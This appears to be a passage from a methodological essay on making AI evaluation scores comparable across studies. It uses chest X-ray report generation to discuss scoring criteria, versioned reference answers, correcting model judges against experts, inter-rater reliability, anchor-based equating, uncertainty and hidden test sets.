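Suppose a doctor orders an X-ray to find out whether a procedure has caused a collapsed lung. The reference set lists a nodule (3 points), its position in the right upper lobe (1 point), the absence of a collapsed lung (3 points) and a slightly enlarged heart (1 point). System A writes, "Nodule in the right lung. No collapsed lung. Old rib fracture." Its score depends on the rules:

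| Rules | System A's score |
|---|---|
| As above | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| The lobe isn't required | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Normal findings don't count | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| A finding that isn't in the reference costs 1 point | 5/8 = 0.63 |

Each of these rules is defensible. If the criterion doesn't specify which one to use, each judge has to choose, and two studies can report different scores for the same sentence without either making a mistake.

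### References with version numbers

Rewritten references keep the original radiologist's mistakes, so a protocol would need at least two radiologists to read each image independently and settle their differences before anyone writes the equivalent versions. Jeong and colleagues' procedure could serve as a model for checking those versions. Two radiologists compared each rewritten report with the original, a third joined if they disagreed, and a fourth, a chest imaging specialist, decided if all three gave different answers.

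The protocol also has to specify how to combine a system's scores against different versions of the reference answer. Taking the highest score makes sense when the versions differ only in style, because a brief report shouldn't lose points for not matching a long one. It makes less sense when two radiologists disagree about the image, since a system could then get full marks for agreeing with the one who was wrong.

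The network recommends three-part version numbers such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when the design of the evaluation changes significantly, the second when evaluators add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. This scheme may be too relaxed for reference answers. Adding a nodule that the radiologist missed could count as fixing a bug, but it would lower the score of every system that also missed the nodule. A safer rule is never to compare scores with different version numbers until someone has rescored the outputs.

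Corrections like this can matter even when there are few of them. The Princeton researchers studied a customer-service benchmark with some wrong official answers. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every system's measured ability to predict its own success improved, because systems were no longer counted as overconfident when they were sure of a right answer that the benchmark had marked wrong.

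The scoring code should have its own identifier and download the matching references automatically, as SacreBLEU does. For private references, the code could run on the organiser's computers instead.

### A fixed judge and its errors

A model judge is easiest to keep unchanged if its weights are public, because anyone can store a copy. A company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only as an online service. Before the company withdraws such a judge, the organisers would need to score the anchor outputs with both the old judge and its replacement.

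The network advises evaluators to check a model judge against people on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a way to use such a sample to correct the judge's average. In its simplest form:

corrected score = judge's average on all outputs + (experts' average − judge's average) on the checked outputs

Suppose the judge accepts 70 percent of the 2,000 statements in one system's reports. Radiologists check 200 of these and accept 65 percent, while the judge accepted 72 percent of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate was 7 points too high on this sample, so the corrected score is 63 percent. If the judge and the radiologists disagreed on about 20 percent of the checked statements, the correction has a standard error of about 3 points. Distinguishing two systems with close scores would require radiologists to check more statements.

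Evaluators would have to make this correction separately for each system. When GPT-4.1 nano judged reports on ProfBench, for example, it was much harsher on o3's than on Grok 4's, so a single correction would not have fixed the scores it gave.

Researchers can also compare judges on shared data. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark to which teams can submit judging methods, and bases its results on correlations. A correlation stays the same if the judge adds 10 points to every score, so a protocol that aims for absolute comparability must also report the judge's average error.

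### How many experts to ask

The HealthBench data give a rough idea of how many experts an evaluation needs. Based on figures from Borgohain and Mariathas, disagreement accounts for about 0.11 (half the disagreement rate of 0.22) of a total variance of about 0.18.

The reliability of one judge is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between cases:

reliability of one judge = 1 − 0.11/0.18 ≈ 0.39

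The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from educational testing, gives the reliability of the average of k judges when one judge has reliability r:

reliability of k judges = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three judges, this is 3 × 0.39 / (1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 0.66.

| Judges per case | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Asking one model the same question three times doesn't provide three independent judges, because the model may repeat the same mistake.

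If a protocol needs only a majority verdict, a third expert has to judge a case only when the first two disagree. This approach always gives the same verdict as having all three judge every case. At a disagreement rate of 22 percent, it takes an average of 2.22 judgments per case instead of 3.

These reliabilities are for single cases, such as whether one reply met one criterion. A benchmark averages over many cases, so judging more cases helps more than judging the same cases repeatedly, as long as the cases are independent and divided among many experts. If one expert judged everything, that person's strictness would shift the whole result. For example, with 3,000 judgments in total, the standard error of a system's average is about 1.0 percentage point if three experts judge each of 1,000 cases, and about 0.8 if one expert judges each of 3,000 cases.

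Repeated judgments are more useful for checking a model judge, because evaluators need to know whether it judged a particular output correctly.

### Why more judges can't repair a different criterion

Adding judges or test items can't remove a difference in criterion, because the difference shifts every judgment of an affected output in the same direction and so doesn't average out.

Suppose study 1 uses the X-ray criterion above and study 2 doesn't count normal findings. System B writes, "Nodule in the right upper lobe. Slightly enlarged heart."

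| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Even if each study used a hundred careful radiologists who agreed perfectly within their study, A would still rank ahead in the first and B in the second. System B failed to answer the doctor's question. Whether that matters is a decision about what reports are for, and data on the radiologists' agreement can't settle it.

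### Anchor outputs

Schools and universities have long had to compare scores from different tests. They usually do this by equating, which Kolen (1988) explains in *Traditional Equating Methodology*. In the simplest design, the same students take both versions of a test. If they average 72 on one and 77 on the other, the second version is about five points easier, and testers can adjust for that.

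Anchor outputs apply the same idea to AI evaluation. Every study scores the same fixed set of outputs alongside those of the systems it tests. The anchors correspond to the students, and the two studies' scoring methods correspond to the two tests. Stored outputs don't change, whereas students may do worse on the second test because they are tired or better because they have practised.

If the anchors have mean m and standard deviation s in each study, a score b from study B converts to study A's scale like this:

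score on A's scale = m_A + (s_A/s_B)(b − m_B)

Suppose the anchors' scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in study A, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8 in study B. A system that scores 58 in B is one standard deviation above the anchors' mean, so its equivalent score in A is 60 + (10/8)(58 − 50) = 70.

The formula uses only the averages and the spreads, so it gives a result even when the two studies measure different things. The next table shows five anchors with these averages and spreads.

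| Anchor | Study A | Study B, if it uses A's criterion | Study B, if it uses another criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 38 | 46 |
| 2 | 55 | 46 | 62 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 65 | 54 | 38 |
| 5 | 75 | 62 | 54 |
| Mean (standard deviation) | 60 (10) | 50 (8) | 50 (8) |

In the third column, the formula converts every anchor's score exactly, so 70 is a sensible estimate for the new system. In the last column, the formula still converts 58 to 70, but the anchors don't support this. The two anchors with scores closest to 58 in B, at 54 and 62, scored 75 and 55 in A. The correlation between the columns is zero, so a score in B doesn't help predict a score in A, and the best guess for any new system is the average score in A, 60.

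The same thing happens with real data. RoSE has both fact-check scores and ratings against the source for GPT-3, BRIO, BART and T0. Linking the two scales through these four systems would convert GPT-3's fact-check score to a rating of 3.29 and BRIO's to 3.76, but judges rated GPT-3 at 3.76 and BRIO at 3.49.

Kolen notes that equating adjusts for how difficult a test is but not for what it covers. Linking can therefore correct for a judge that is equally strict with every system, such as the small Nemotron model in ProfBench, but not for one that is strict mainly with o3.

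### Choosing and checking the anchors

The anchors also have to resemble the outputs that the study compares. Kolen shows why with an example of two groups of students who take different tests with some questions in common. The first group gets 70 percent of type I questions right and 80 percent of type II, and the second does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75 percent. But if three-quarters of the common questions are type I, the groups score 72.5 and 77.5 percent on them, and the second group wrongly looks better.

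If the anchors for X-ray reports were all long and detailed, they could give a misleading link for systems that write briefly. The set should include brief and long reports, good and bad ones, and some written by people. Reports from the nine models that Jeong and colleagues tested would be a reasonable start.

Educational testers have also found that links between tests don't last. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes a study from the early 1970s that linked eight commercial reading tests, using about 200,000 students to set national norms for the scores. The tests changed so quickly that the results were already out of date when published. The links also differed between racial groups, so one conversion table didn't work equally well for everyone. Similarly, a link based on systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail might fail for a general-purpose model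 such as GPT-3.

Incentives can also invalidate a link between two tests. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on a national test with no consequences for schools, probably because teaching had moved closer to what the state tests covered. A link between two benchmarks could fail in the same way if AI developers train their systems for one of them.

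Before using a link, researchers can leave out one anchor at a time and predict its score from the others. If the prediction errors are as large as the score gaps between systems, they shouldn't publish converted scores. *Linking or Equating Scores*, a guide to these methods, lists admitting that the data can't support a link as one of the options.

Linking is therefore a poor substitute for a common criterion. California once considered letting each school district choose its own commercial test and then linking the results. Many experts said the tests were too different, and others feared that districts would pick whichever test suited them best. According to the National Research Council, the state dropped the plan and chose one test for everyone. In AI evaluation, anchors are most useful for detecting that two studies disagree and for connecting successive versions of the same protocol.

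### Uncertainty, reversals and the record

Published error bars usually cover only part of the uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two quantities that people call accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the benchmark's questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because another set of questions might have been harder. Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

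Neither quantity includes the variation that comes from having different people write the reference answers. Suppose radiologists at one hospital wrote all the references, and using references from another hospital with the same written criterion would typically change a system's score by 3 points. If the score also has a standard error of 1.3 points from the choice of 1,000 X-rays, the combined standard error is √(1.3² + 3²), or about 3.3 points. Using 10,000 X-rays lowers this only to 3.0 points. Keeping 1,000 X-rays but using equal numbers of references from four hospitals lowers it to 2.0 points.

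When two systems have close scores, a count of how often their ranking reverses may be easier to understand than a combined error. If a leaderboard showed how often Libra and CheXOne swapped places with the rewritten references, a hospital would have good reason not to choose between them on rank alone.

A public record such as Every Eval Ever would then need to include the version of the criterion and references, the judge, the anchors' scores and the reversal counts. The network also advises keeping both the judge's logs and the tested system's outputs. Other researchers can then use the judge's verdict on each finding to see which findings caused a difference between two scores.

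### A shared standard could preserve a bad criterion

A protocol that everyone uses could make a poor criterion harder to replace. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on testing AI systems discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. BLEU is an example of this risk, since SacreBLEU made its scores more comparable without making them a better guide to what human judges preferred.

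An expiry date for each version would reduce this risk. Before renewing a version, the organisers could ask experts who haven't seen the criterion to compare a sample of outputs. If the experts' preferences regularly contradicted the scores, the organisers would have to revise the criterion or explain why it should differ from those preferences. If they saved the outputs, they could rescore older systems under the new version and still track progress over time.

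This wouldn't stop developers from training for the current version, but they already train for popular benchmarks whose criteria nobody has written down in full. It would also be slow, since experts have to notice a problem before anyone can fix it.

### Local needs

Hospitals and companies want different things from an AI system, and a single score can't reflect them all. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) takes this view and describes a four-stage method that lets each organization design tests around its own goals.

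Much of the conflict disappears if the protocol shares judgments about individual findings and lets users choose the weights. In the X-ray example, the record would show that system A reported the nodule and the absence of a collapsed lung but missed the lobe and the heart. A hospital that doesn't care about normal findings could calculate the score of 0.60 from this record without asking a radiologist for new judgments. Hospitals with different weights still couldn't compare their total scores, but they could compare the judgments about each finding.

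Reweighting works only for things that someone has judged. If the criterion makes measurements optional and nobody records them, a hospital that needs measurements will have to do its own evaluation.

### References that leak into training data

Publishing the references makes them easy for other researchers to check, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or by accident. A system that has memorized a radiologist's report can reproduce its content without using the image. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers prepare for such contamination.

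The network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST is trying this in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can't see the test data in advance, and the first tests are for models that process both images and text.

Outsiders can't find errors in a hidden reference, such as a missing nodule. A protocol could use a public set for development and a hidden set for official scores, then publish each hidden set when a new one replaces it. Outside experts could then find its errors, although late. The anchor reports also need to be hidden until they are replaced and then published, since a developer who knows which ones score best could train a system to imitate them.

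A hidden set also limits the choice of judge. If the judge is a company's online service, the organisers have to send it the references, and the company may have a system in the competition. An open-weight judge running on the organisers' own computers avoids this problem.

### Systems that are better than the experts

As systems improve, matching an expert's answer becomes a less useful goal. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Singhal and colleagues in which physicians preferred a language model's answers to clinicians' on most of the qualities they rated. When a system's answer is already better than the reference, improving it further can lower a similarity-based score.

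The rule for additions is a partial solution. If system A reports an old rib fracture that the reference omits, a radiologist looks at the image again, and if the fracture is there, it goes into the next version of the references. The reference set then lists what experts have confirmed so far, and it can become better than any one expert's report. TREC's pooling follows the same principle.

The organisers could also include the reference answers anonymously in a blind comparison with the systems' answers. If experts regularly preferred the systems' answers, as RoSE's judges preferred the models' summaries to the journalists' highlights, the references would no longer be a suitable standard for overall quality. They might still be useful as a list of required facts.

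Both remedies work only if experts can recognize a better answer when they see one. A radiologist can often confirm a fracture after someone points it out. But if a system detects a disease from a pattern that no radiologist can see, only later evidence, such as a biopsy or the patient's recovery, can show whether the system was right.
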